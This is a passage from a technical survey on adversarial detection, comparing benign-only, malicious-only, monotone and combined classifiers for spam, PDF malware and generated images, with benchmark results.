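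For continuous features, a similar condition that compares volumes is enough. The best hard rule then accepts the smallest region containing a share 1 − δ of the benign inputs. In the example above, this region is the disc.

An attacker who starts from (4, 0) and can move at most 1.5 doesn't meet the condition, because she can send inputs near (4, 0) but not near (−4, 0), though the two areas are equally rare among benign data. The half-plane catches everything she can send, since she can't get below x₁ = 2.5, while the disc accepts her input at (2.5, 0). The theorem therefore supports a closed region when the defender has little idea where attacks will come from, but not when the defender knows the attacker's starting point and the attacker can't move far from it.

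For adversaries who do meet the condition, the 2006 paper proves that the best hard rule also solves a two-class problem in which the second class is spread evenly over all possible inputs, which gives a theoretical basis for using artificial outliers. The 2010 paper turns this result into an algorithm that avoids filling the whole space with them. The algorithm divides the space into grid cells, generates artificial points only in cells that contain a benign training example, trains a two-class classifier on the benign and artificial points, and sets a threshold on its score. It flags every input in any other cell, so the region is closed by construction. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that this region approaches the ideal one as the sample grows. With hundreds of features, however, most new benign inputs would fall in cells without a training example unless the sample were enormous or the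 cells very large.

### Why a random verdict can help

If the adversary may choose any distribution, every hard rule fails, because she can send only inputs that the rule accepts. A soft rule can do slightly better by ignoring the input and flagging everything with the same probability δ. It then catches a share δ of attacks whatever she does, but if δ is limited to 1%, it misses 99% of them. Flagging the rarest inputs is still the best hard rule in this case, but only because every hard rule has a detection rate of zero.

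El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore require the adversary's distribution to differ from the benign one by a minimum amount Λ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ Λ

The sum is large if the attacker often sends inputs that are rare among benign data, so the constraint stops her from sending only common ones. The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), would not restrict her, because she could make it as large as she liked by almost never sending one input and otherwise attacking as before.

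A randomized rule can catch attacks that a hard rule misses at the same false positive rate. Suppose benign inputs take one common form 80% of the time and ten rare forms 2% of the time each, the false positive limit is 10%, and the adversary cannot produce the common form. (With base-2 logarithms, setting Λ to log₂ 50, or 5.64, has exactly this effect.) A hard rule can flag only five of the ten rare forms, so an adversary who knows the rule always gets through by using one of the other five. A soft rule that flags each rare form half the time also has a 10% false positive rate, but it catches half of all attacks whichever rare form the adversary uses.

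El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that in the general case, unless the game reduces to the unrestricted one, the adversary's best distribution never needs more than two different inputs. This lets them compute the best soft rule by linear programming. They compared it with the best hard rule on random benign distributions over 50 possible inputs, with a false positive limit of 5%. Neither rule helped much when Λ was small. The soft rule missed clearly fewer attacks over a wide middle range of Λ, but lost this advantage once Λ was large enough. Randomness does not always help. With sixteen inputs of benign probability 5% each, one of 20%, a false positive limit of 20% and Λ = 3, they found no soft rule better than flagging every input at the same rate.

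Computing the rule requires a value for Λ, which a defender with only benign data doesn't have. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest that biometric systems could estimate it by measuring how much people differ from one another. Spam and malware have no natural equivalent, because attackers can change how far their inputs are from benign ones.

The analysis also considers only one attempt at a time. Against the soft rule in the small case, a spammer who sends 1,000 messages gets about 500 through, compared with all 1,000 against the hard rule. But an intruder who needs to get in only once, and can try again after a failure, succeeds after two attempts on average. Randomising the verdict gives little protection against such an intruder unless the system also limits attempts.

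## What does training on malicious examples alone achieve?

A one-class classifier trained on malicious examples accepts everything that doesn't resemble a known attack. An attacker can therefore evade it by changing her input in any way that makes it unlike earlier attacks, even if the result doesn't look benign.

The earlier example had benign inputs around (0, 0) and known malicious ones around (4, 0). Suppose both have the same bell-shaped spread. A detector that flags everything inside a disc around (4, 0) has a 1% false positive rate if the radius is 1.86. It catches 82% of malicious inputs, compared with 95% for the half-plane detector. An attacker starting at (4, 0) has to move 1.86 to leave the disc, slightly more than the 1.67 that gets her past the half-plane detector. But she can move to (5.86, 0), which is further from the benign data than her starting point, or to (4, 1.86),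 which changes only x₂. Changing x₂ alone would never get her past the half-plane detector or into a disc of radius 3.03 around the benign data. The disc detector also accepts the unusual malicious input at (4, 6) unchanged.

Signature matching has the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes how traditional antivirus software computes signatures from a program and its behaviour and looks them up in a database of known malware. This catches known malware but misses new malware. A signature that matches one exact file is a region containing a single point. A one-class classifier trained on malware extends the region to similar files but still lets unfamiliar ones through.

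### PJScan

Laskov and Šrndić (2011), in *Static Detection of Malicious JavaScript-Bearing PDF Documents*, trained their detector on malicious examples alone because they had little benign data. The detector, PJScan, looks for malicious scripts in PDF files, a common means of attack at the time. Few harmless PDF files contain scripts, and confirming that a script is harmless takes a lot of manual work. Malicious examples were plentiful in malware collections.

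PJScan extracts the scripts from a file and breaks them into tokens, such as names, brackets and text strings. All names become the same token, so renaming a variable does not change the tokens. PJScan then records which sequences of four tokens occur as a row of ones and zeros, which it scales to length 1. A one-class support vector machine with ν = 0.15 fits a ball around the malicious training files. PJScan flags files inside the ball and accepts the rest.

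Laskov and Šrndić collected 65,942 PDF files from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. At least one program had flagged 15,279 of the 16,239 files with scripts. The researchers examined the other 960 by hand and judged 52 malicious. They trained PJScan on one part of the flagged files, tested it on the rest, and then swapped the two parts.

PJScan detected 84.8% of the flagged files, about as expected when the ball can leave out up to 15% of its training data. It also detected 71% of the 52 files that every antivirus program had missed. Its false positive rate was 16% among harmless files with scripts, but only 0.37% among all harmless files, because most contain no script and PJScan never classifies those as malicious. The training used no benign examples, but Laskov and Šrndić needed them to choose the ν and token sequence length that gave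 the best trade-off between detection and false positives. The results are therefore probably better than malicious data alone would allow.

The token sequences with the most weight were ordinary programming patterns, such as calling a function or storing text in a variable. They were useful signs of malware only because harmless scripts in PDF files were simple, often just setting the zoom level. In effect, PJScan separated real programs from trivial commands, so it tended to misclassify harmless files that contained real programs and attacks that used trivial scripts. Of the 15 new attacks that PJScan missed, 11 contained a single short line that fetched the attack code from the document's metadata, which PJScan didn't check.

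An attacker can also move a script outside the ball by adding code. Suppose a malicious script has 100 different token sequences, and the attacker adds useless code containing 300 more, none of which occur in known malware. Because PJScan scales every file's vector to length 1, the script's similarity to each training file falls by half. Laskov and Šrndić acknowledge that useless code could make a malicious script look anomalous. They expect attackers without the training data to find it hard to guess what to add, but an attacker can collect malware and train a substitute classifier.

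In his dissertation, Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, reviews later tests of PJScan by other researchers:

- On a collection about two years newer than its training data, PJScan could process only 3.9% of the files, but its accuracy on those was 82%.
- Replacing the component that extracts scripts raised the detection rate from 68% to over 94%, so most of the misses in that test had little to do with the one-class region.
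- In a small poisoning test with 65 malicious files, corrupting 22% of the training data lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 69.3%.
- PJScan did better than other detectors, including newer ones, at finding malicious scripts inserted into benign PDF files, but it missed malicious programs and PDF files embedded in them.

In none of these tests did an attacker pad a script to move it outside the ball. Šrndić reports that later detectors tended to be more accurate but much slower.

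### Evidence that padding cannot cancel

PJScan did well on scripts hidden in benign files because it ignores everything in a file except the scripts, so the benign content around them cannot count in the attacker's favour. A designer can get the same protection within the feature space by making sure that adding a feature never lowers the score. Formally, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then

g(x) ≤ g(x′)

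A function with this property is monotone. A weighted sum is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Its constant must then be negative, or the detector would flag every input.

A hypothetical malware detector checks whether a program records keystrokes (a), connects to the internet (b) or contains a spell checker (c). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the detector flags programs that score zero or more. An ordinary two-class classifier might learn the score 3a + 2b − 5c − 1. If the feature weights had to be non-negative, it might instead learn 3a + 2b − 2.5.

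| Program | Features | Ordinary score | Non-negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | a, b | 4, flagged | 2.5, flagged |
| The same malware, padded with a spell checker | a, b, c | −1, accepted | 2.5, flagged |
| Word processor | b, c | −4, accepted | −0.5, accepted |
| Simpler malware | b | 1, flagged | −0.5, accepted |

Padding defeats the ordinary detector but not the non-negative one, which has the weaknesses shown in the last two rows. It cannot use the spell checker to recognise the word processor as harmless, so it needs more evidence before it flags anything, and it misses the simpler malware. It also misses malware if the attacker manages to hide the keystroke recording.

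The non-negative detector's acceptance region isn't closed, because c can take any value without affecting the score. The detector resists padding because adding to an input can't move it into that region. A signature that matches a particular byte sequence anywhere in a file is also monotone, since adding material elsewhere doesn't remove the sequence.

Unlike PJScan, these detectors learn from both classes. The benign examples help determine which features get a weight of zero and how much malicious evidence is enough to flag a file. The constraint only prevents benign features from offsetting malicious ones when a detector classifies a file.

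### Malware and spam

Attackers routinely add benign features to malware, according to Microsoft. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested non-negative weights against an attacker who knows the detector perfectly but can only add content. They trained two malware detectors on two million files. One was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other was a weighted sum over short byte sequences. Setting any negative weight to zero after each training step can enforce the constraint.

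Appending an unused section to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary MalConv, but only 0.6% past the non-negative version. Adding the 41 most benign byte sequences got every file past the ordinary weighted sum, but none past the non-negative one. Adding seven words got all spam past one spam filter, and adding four got all of it past another. With non-negative weights, adding words no longer worked at all.

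The cost in accuracy without an attack varied widely:

| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Non-negative accuracy | Ordinary detection rate | Non-negative detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam, 2006 data | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam, 2007 data | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

The 0.6% of files that evaded the non-negative MalConv show how the guarantee can fail. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a padding value, and training had made this value a weak sign of malware. An appended section replaces some of the padding, so adding bytes removed a malicious feature. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

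*Mal2GCN* (2021), a paper on a later malware detector with non-negative weights, reports that other researchers evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content. It attributes the weakness to the network's first layer, which converts each byte value into a list of learned numbers. Byte values are labels with no natural order, so replacing padding with another byte can lower some of these numbers even if every weight in the network is non-negative. The score therefore has to be monotonic in what the attacker can change, not only in the first layer's output.

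In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with a fully monotone network for features that are present or absent, then relaxed the constraint to regain accuracy, but relaxing it gives up the guarantee.

Incer and colleagues used decision trees, which can be monotone without being weighted sums, and checked which features an attacker can easily change in only one direction. Malware can easily open extra files, for example, but may need the ones it already opens. An attacker can remove a digital signature but can hardly get one from a trusted company, so the researchers set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept 8 of the original 13 categories, one of them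 only in part.

The data came from 1.1 million programs on VirusTotal. To imitate real use, each of five tests used scans from before a set date for training and the scans that followed for testing. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The difference of about 13 percentage points combines the effects of the constraint and the dropped features.

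A system can avoid most of that loss by running both detectors and flagging whatever either one flags. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker cannot get those samples past it by making only the changes that Incer and colleagues consider easy. The ordinary detector caught another 17%, but an attacker may be able to evade it. The guarantee depends on whether Incer and colleagues are right about what is hard to remove, and they expect that attackers could often replace a suspicious library function with some effort.

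### Generated images

A recent detector for AI-generated images ignores benign evidence mainly to avoid errors that arise without any attacker. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) examined two existing detectors whose training data included real photographs compressed with WEBP, a common way to shrink image files. The generated training images had not been compressed this way, so both detectors learned to treat traces of WEBP compression as a sign of a real photograph. Compressing a generated image therefore made both detectors rate it as more likely to be real.

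Rajan and Lee keep the trained network but replace its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of non-negative features. They retrain this layer on both real and generated images and set any negative weight to zero. A feature can then count as evidence that an image is generated, but not that it is real.

They measured average precision, which is 100 if every generated image gets a higher score than every real one. On images from FLUX, a newer generator, the change raised average precision from 57 to 99 for one detector and from 81 to 91 for the other. The improvement was even larger for real photographs in which a generator had redrawn about half of the pixels, with increases from 6 to 97 and from 50 to nearly 100. Random scores would give about 5 on these photographs. The untouched half of such a photograph works like padding, because its evidence of a real image outweighs the traces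 of generation. On generators that the original detectors already handled well, the new versions did about as well or slightly better, so ignoring benign evidence doesn't always reduce accuracy.

The method gives weaker protection against an attacker than a fully monotone detector. It constrains only the last layer, so the features that layer receives can rise or fall in any way as pixels change. A feature might measure the absence of something typical of real photographs, and adding that property would then lower the score. Constraining the whole network during training made it worse at recognising real images. The modified detector still treated enlarged real photographs as more likely to be generated. Rajan and Lee tested compression, resizing and partial redrawing, but did not test an attacker who searches for the change that lowers the score most.

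### Adding, removing and rewriting

The designs differ in which changes they resist:

| Detector | Adding content | Removing malicious features | Rewriting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of a whole file | No resistance | No resistance | No resistance |
| One-class region around malicious examples | Resists only additions that its features ignore | Little resistance | Catches versions that stay close to known attacks |
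| Fully monotone detector | Cannot be evaded if additions only raise features | Resists only if removal would break the attack | Catches versions that keep enough malicious features |
| Stay-Positive | Resists in tests with redrawn photographs, without a guarantee | No guarantee | Not applicable |

Malware authors can rewrite a program automatically with a packer, a tool that hides the program's contents until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to systems that run a program and observe what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonic constraint to the logs of such systems, so further activity can only make a program look more malicious. Incer and colleagues instead treat the use of any packer as suspicious, assuming that an attacker who already uses one would find it hard to stop.

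Monotone detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes. Incer and colleagues trained theirs on data up to March 2013. It caught 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 47% over the same period.

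## How much accuracy is lost by ignoring one class?

A detector trained only on benign examples loses little accuracy if it has few features, or if malicious inputs differ from benign ones in many features at once. It loses a lot if they differ in only a handful of features out of hundreds. A two-class classifier can learn from malicious examples which features matter, but a benign-only detector has to treat every deviation as suspicious, so ordinary variation in irrelevant features hides the deviations that matter.

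### Deviation in every direction

Extending the earlier example of the half-plane and the disc to more than two features shows the size of the loss. Suppose benign inputs have d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Malicious inputs have the same spread, but their first feature has mean δ. The task is to catch 95% of malicious inputs at a false positive rate of 1%.

The ideal two-class rule is still the half-plane, which flags inputs whose first feature exceeds 2.33. Since 95% of malicious inputs have a first feature above δ − 1.64, δ has to be 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97, however many other features there are.

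The benign-only detector accepts a ball around the origin, which means all inputs with

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ R²

Among benign inputs, this sum of squares has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, mean d and standard deviation √(2d). R² is the value that 1% of benign inputs exceed, which is 9.21 for two features and 576.5 for 500. Among malicious inputs, the sum has a noncentral chi-square distribution with mean d + δ² and standard deviation √(2d + 4δ²). The required δ leaves 5% of that distribution below R². The second column below gives this δ, found numerically. The third gives the share of malicious inputs the ball catches at δ = 3.97, where the two-class rule catches 95%.

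| Features | δ the ball needs for 95% detection | Ball's detection rate at δ = 3.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 86% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 57% |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11% |
| 500 | 11.8 | 3.5% |

With 500 features, a shift of 3.97 raises the average squared distance from 500 to about 516. The squared distance for benign inputs already has a standard deviation of 32, so the shift is hard to detect. For large d, the δ required for the ball grows with the fourth root of the number of features, so multiplying the number of features by 16 roughly doubles it.

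More benign training data would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the designer knows the benign distribution exactly. The ball is also the smallest region that contains 99% of benign inputs, and the designer could improve on it only by knowing something about where malicious inputs lie. *Analysis of the Effect of Unexpected Outliers* (2018), a paper on classifying chemical spectra, makes the similar point that examples of a single class can fully support only one side of the boundary.

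The loss is smaller when an attack changes many features. If all 500 features shift by the same amount, the benign-only ball needs a shift of 0.53 standard deviations in each to detect the attack, compared with 0.18 for the two-class rule. Extra features help the ball in this case because the total shift grows with the square root of their number, while the total shift needed for detection grows only with the fourth root.

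A designer can therefore recover accuracy by choosing features well. Perera and colleagues say features should be compact, meaning that inputs of the same class get similar values, and descriptive, meaning that inputs of different classes get different values. Benign data are enough to check compactness, but checking descriptiveness requires examples from other classes or expert knowledge of what attacks change.

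Experiments with irrelevant features show the same pattern. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection methods on 57 datasets and added random features, up to half as many as each dataset already had. Ordinary two-class methods lost at most 5% of their AUC, while some methods that use no labels, and some designed to work with only a few, lost up to 10%. These losses are far smaller than in the calculation, partly because the experiments increased the number of features by at most half, while the calculation increased it from 2 to 500.

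### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because most inputs to a real detector are benign. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours.

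In general, with a detection rate D, a false positive rate F and a malicious share π, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

This share is the detector's precision. When π is tiny, raising D from 95% to 100% hardly changes it, while halving F nearly doubles it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued on these grounds that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are.

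For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0095%, or about one benign input in 10,500. Keeping 95% detection at that rate requires a δ of 5.4 for the two-class rule and 14.0 for the ball with 500 features, so rare attacks are a problem for both detectors but a bigger one for the ball.

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines the difficulties of using machine learning for network intrusion detection. Stanford lecture slides that cite the paper recommend narrowing the system's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection. They also recommend combining features over suitable time intervals, processing alerts before an analyst sees them, and attaching information that helps the analyst inspect them faster. A narrower scope especially helps a benign-only detector, because traffic from a single application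 varies less than traffic from a whole network, so the region the detector accepts as benign can be smaller.

### What a few labelled anomalies recover

Anomaly detection benchmarks give some idea of how much labels improve accuracy, but most train their "unsupervised" methods on an unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous examples, not on benign data alone. The anomalies can distort the model of normal data, so these results probably understate how accurate a detector trained only on benign data can be.

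In ADBench, most semi-supervised methods, which learn from a few labels and many unlabelled examples, beat the best unsupervised method with only 1% of the anomalies in the training data labelled. Most ordinary two-class methods needed 10%. With 1% labelled, the median AUC was 0.76 for semi-supervised methods and 0.61 for two-class ones; with 5%, it was 0.81 and 0.73.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 36 methods and 61 datasets. It reports the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which suits rare anomalies better than AUC. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that ranks inputs at random gets roughly the share of anomalies in the data. The table compares the median unsupervised method with CatBoost, a general two-class method that combines many decision trees, and DevNet, a neural network designed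 to learn from a few labelled anomalies.

| Method | Anomalies labelled | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median unsupervised | none | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.093 |
| DevNet | 1% | 0.555 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| CatBoost | 1% | 0.521 | 0.448 | 0.143 |
| DevNet | 10% | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.512 |
| CatBoost | 10% | 0.715 | 0.635 | 0.317 |
| DevNet | 100% | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.705 |
| CatBoost | 100% | 0.883 | 0.802 | 0.686 |

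On tabular data, CatBoost with 1% of anomalies labelled closes 30% of the gap between the median unsupervised method and CatBoost with every label. With 10% labelled, it closes 68%. On text, CatBoost closes only 8% and 38% of the gap with the same shares of labels, though DevNet gains much more from them. A two-class method with a few labels can also do worse than an unsupervised method with none. XGBoost, which combines decision trees like CatBoost, scored 0.241 on tabular data with 1% of anomalies labelled.

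On text, DevNet outperforms CatBoost at every share of labels, and on images it still does so at 10%. On tables, its lead is gone once the share reaches 10%. *FlexTab* (2026) reports a similar reversal on tables for a pretrained model. The version trained for anomaly detection leads when 1% of anomalies are labelled and falls slightly behind near full labelling. Pretraining has also reduced the number of labels needed for a good result. In tests by Yao and colleagues, LimiX, a model pretrained for tables in general, reached 0.641 with five labelled anomalies per dataset.

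Wei and Armanfard (2026) tested benign-only training separately in *ICLAD*. Their detector is a pretrained network that takes a training set as context and scores new inputs without further training. Averaged over ADBench's 57 datasets, its AUC was 0.84 with benign-only data and 0.75 with an unlabelled mixture. Labelling 10% of the anomalies in a mixture raised the AUC by about 10%, so clean benign data and a modest number of labels seem to help about equally. The comparison is rough because the three settings used different training and test sets.

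However, clean training data matter a great deal. A version of the network pretrained solely on benign-only tasks scored 0.84 with clean data and 0.68 when the training data contained unlabelled anomalies. An operator who trains on last month's traffic, assuming it was harmless, may get a score much closer to 0.68.

### Anomalies unlike the labelled ones

Labels help most when future anomalies resemble past ones. Han and colleagues created four types of artificial anomaly and found that labels clearly helped only when the anomalies formed clusters. For the other types, such as points that were unusual only relative to their neighbours, most methods with labels did worse than the best unsupervised method for that type. An operator would have to know the type in advance to choose that method, so unsupervised detection may do less well in practice.

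Yao and colleagues trained detectors on some classes of anomaly and tested them on others. When the known anomalies lay far from the normal data, DevNet and similar methods did best on those classes, but their performance dropped sharply as new classes appeared. On images of metal nuts, DevNet gave high anomaly scores to the kinds of defect it had trained on and scores near zero to new ones. GANomaly, which models normal data, flagged both but also produced many false alarms.

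*A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) argues that one-class classifiers can be more reliable than ordinary ones when test outliers differ significantly from the labelled ones. The newer benchmark supports this only in part. The performance of methods that model normal data was stable as new classes appeared, but usually low. CatBoost and the pretrained models for tables remained competitive even when most anomalies were new. None of these tests included an attacker who searches for inputs the classifier will accept, so they measure performance on ordinary novelty and provide little evidence about evasion.

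### When benign data change

Any detector can lose accuracy when its inputs change, but a closed region can lose accuracy when they change in any direction. In the two-feature example, suppose the benign mean of the second feature moves from 0 to 1. The half-plane ignores that feature, so its false positive rate stays at 1%, while the disc's rises to 4%. If the mean moves to 2, the disc flags 20% of benign inputs. The half-plane does worse than the disc only when the change is towards the known attacks. If the benign mean of the first feature moves to 1, the half-plane flags 9% of benign inputs and the disc flags 4%.

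A small change in every feature has a much larger effect when there are many features. Suppose the standard deviation of every feature grows by 5%. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3% for the half-plane and to 1.5% for the disc. For the ball with 500 features, it rises from 1% to 23%, because 500 small increases add up in the sum of squares. With the million inputs from before, that is about 230,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

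Such changes have ordinary causes. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, mention new network protocols, system updates and security patches, and warn that unhandled changes increase false alarms and missed attacks. For images, *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives new lighting, poses and backgrounds as examples. *AnoShift* (2022) tests detectors on gradual change in network traffic. Detectors trained on its data from 2006 to 2010 perform progressively worse on traffic from 2011 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015.

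Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it requires new data that someone has checked. A two-class detector needs fresh labels, and a benign-only one needs fresh traffic without attacks in it. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) warns that a detector that adapts to every input also absorbs the anomalies, and proposes adapting only to selected inputs. Repeated anomalies make this problem worse for detectors that learn from unlabelled data. When Han and colleagues repeated the anomalies in their datasets six times, the median unsupervised method lost 16% of its AUC, while methods with labels lost almost nothing. An attacker who sends many copies of an attack could have the same effect on a detector that retrains on unchecked inputs.

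Some systems look for a change first and adapt only when they find one. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, proposed one called OWAD, which also picks out the inputs that best explain the change. OWAD penalises updates to the model's most important parameters to keep the detector from forgetting what it has learned. Mousavipour and colleagues replace manual labels with labels that the detector assigns itself, and they report F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, up to 11.7% higher than OWAD's. This saves work, but an attack that the detector mistakes for benign traffic then enters the next round of training labelled as benign.

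### A looser region or more alarms

An operator with too many false alarms can enlarge the region, but will then miss more attacks. The table shows three thresholds for the ball with 500 features. It again assumes 100 malicious inputs in a million, but now uses δ = 11.8, the value at which the ball catches 95% of malicious inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the distance from a typical malicious input to the ball.

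| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Distance to the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 82 | 1,000 | 8% | 0.7 |
| 0.01% | 63 | 100 | 39% | 0.3 |

Loosening the region loses 13 of the 95 detections but removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, which many operators would accept. However, it also makes evasion easier, and even the tightest ball is easy to enter. Its radius is 24.0 and a typical malicious input is about 25.3 from the origin, so an attacker can get inside by shrinking every feature by 5%, a move of about 1.3. Against the two-class rule, with the same δ and a false positive rate of 1%, she would have to move 9.5. When the malicious examples are representative, ignoring them reduces security as well as accuracy.

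Loosening the region after benign data changes reduces accuracy even more. If the standard deviation of every benign feature has grown by 5%, the operator can restore a 1% false positive rate by increasing the ball's radius by 5%. If malicious inputs haven't changed, the detection rate then falls from 95% to 54%. Retraining with the same features can't avoid this loss, because the benign inputs are now more spread out.

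The alternative is to keep the region tight and reduce the work each alarm creates. A system can send flagged inputs to a slower automatic check instead of blocking them, and pass only the remaining ones to an analyst. Checking alarms also produces labelled attacks, which the benchmarks suggest are useful even in small numbers. In the table's example, finding five real attacks takes about 530 checks at a false positive rate of 1% and about 66 at 0.1%. But these labels come only from attacks that the detector already catches, so they give no direct information about attacks inside the region.

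## How does a one-and-a-half-class classifier work, and what did the tests show?

A one-and-a-half-class classifier runs a two-class model, a benign-only model and a malicious-only model on the same input. It accepts the input if the three scores together resemble those of benign inputs. In tests on spam, PDF malware and photographs, it was harder to evade than the two-class model alone and almost as accurate when not under attack. However, it didn't stop attackers who targeted the whole system. In most of the successful attacks on photographs, the system accepted the image even though the benign-only model rejected it.

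### Three members and a combiner

A two-class model knows which features matter but leaves empty space open, and a benign-only model does the reverse. Biggio and Corona proposed using both. Many earlier defences against evasion took a lot of computation and assumed that attackers would change inputs in a particular way. This one assumes only that malicious inputs may turn up anywhere in the feature space. It handles an input in four steps:

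1. The system extracts the features x.
2. Three members each compute a score from x: d₁ from the two-class model, d₂ from the benign-only model and d₃ from the malicious-only model.
3. The combiner, a one-class classifier trained on the scores of benign examples, turns the three scores into one.
4. The system compares this final score with a threshold and accepts or flags the input.

The members can be classifiers of any type. Biggio and Corona used support vector machines for all of them and a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel as the combiner, which gives

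f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖d(x) − d(xᵢ)‖²) + b

Here d(x) stands for the three scores (d₁(x), d₂(x), d₃(x)), the xᵢ are benign examples, and the system accepts x if f(x) is at least zero. This is the one-class support vector machine from earlier with b = −ρ, except that it compares scores instead of features.

The combiner has only three inputs, so it avoids most of the accuracy loss of a benign-only model with hundreds of features. If the two-class model separates benign and malicious inputs well, the combiner can too, even when the other two models are poor detectors.

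The malicious-only member would be easy to evade on its own. Inside the system, its score also has to look normal. An input gets an unusual score if it resembles known attacks either much more or much less than benign inputs do.

The combiner accepts a closed region in the space of scores, but the corresponding region in the space of features may not be closed. If all three members use Gaussian kernels, each score approaches a constant as an input moves away from all the training data. All remote inputs therefore get nearly the same three scores, and the combiner accepts either all of them or none. A designer can check which by running the combiner on the three constants.

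### Separate data for the combiner

The combiner has to learn from examples that the members weren't trained on. In the earlier hexagon example with γ = 5, the one-class model gave its six training points a score of 0.169 and almost everything else a score near zero. A combiner trained on those six scores would learn that benign inputs score 0.169, so it would flag nearly all new benign inputs.

Barni and colleagues, who adapted the design to detect manipulated photographs, divided 7,997 uncompressed photographs as follows:

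| Photographs | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Choosing the members' settings |
| 5,000 | Training the members |
| 300 | Choosing the combiner's settings |
| 700 | Training the combiner |
| 997 | Testing the complete system |

They made the manipulated images by processing copies of the photographs in each group.

To choose settings for the one-class models, they tried many combinations of γ and ν and kept the one with the lowest weighted error:

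α × (share of untouched images flagged) + β × (share of manipulated images accepted)

The weights on the two error rates, α for flagging untouched images and β for accepting manipulated ones, were equal for the two-class member. They were α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 for the two one-class members, and α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 for the combiner. To illustrate the effect, one setting might flag 10% of untouched images and accept 5% of manipulated ones, while another flags 20% and accepts 2%. The first has the lower weighted error under equal weights (7.5% against 11%), but the second does under weights of 0.2 and 0.8 (5.6% against 6%).

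The unequal weights produce a small region around untouched images and a large one around manipulated images, both of which make it harder for an attacker to pass off a manipulated image as untouched. The weights also cause more false alarms, which Barni and colleagues accepted because they found that the two-class member kept the whole system accurate. Even tuning the benign-only member requires manipulated images, but the two-class member needs them anyway.

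### Spam and PDF malware

Biggio and Corona tested the design on emails and PDF files. They described each of 5,000 emails from a public collection by the presence or absence of 500 words, selected from more than 20,000, and used a weighted sum as the two-class member. They described each of 2,000 PDF files by how often each of 114 keywords occurred, up to a maximum of 100, and used a two-class member with a Gaussian kernel. In both cases they trained on a random half of the data, tested on the other half, and averaged the results of five such splits.

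The tests measured the average detection rate at false positive rates of up to 1%. The spammer could add or disguise any word, up to a maximum number of changes, while the malware author could only add keywords.

The perfect-knowledge attacker could compute how each feature affects the final score. Because the combiner works on the members' scores, the chain rule gives the slope of the whole system:

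∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖d(x) − d(xᵢ)‖²) (d(x) − d(xᵢ))ᵀ J(x)

J(x) is a table whose three rows contain the slopes of the three members. The attacker changes the features with the steepest slopes and repeats this until her budget runs out. She also starts from several points and keeps the best result. The limited-knowledge attacker did the same to a substitute system. She trained it on a fifth as much data as the real system used (500 emails for spam), with labels from the real detector.

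Without an attack, the combined system and the two-class filter were both very accurate on spam, and about equally so. The two one-class members did very badly, as one would expect with 500 features and such a low limit on false positives. As the number of changed words grew, the two-class filter's detection rate fell sharply against both attackers, while the combined system's fell more gradually. The one-class members therefore made the system harder to evade, even though they were almost useless as spam filters. This is plausibly because they only had to give altered emails scores that legitimate emails rarely get, rather than separate spam from legitimate mail.

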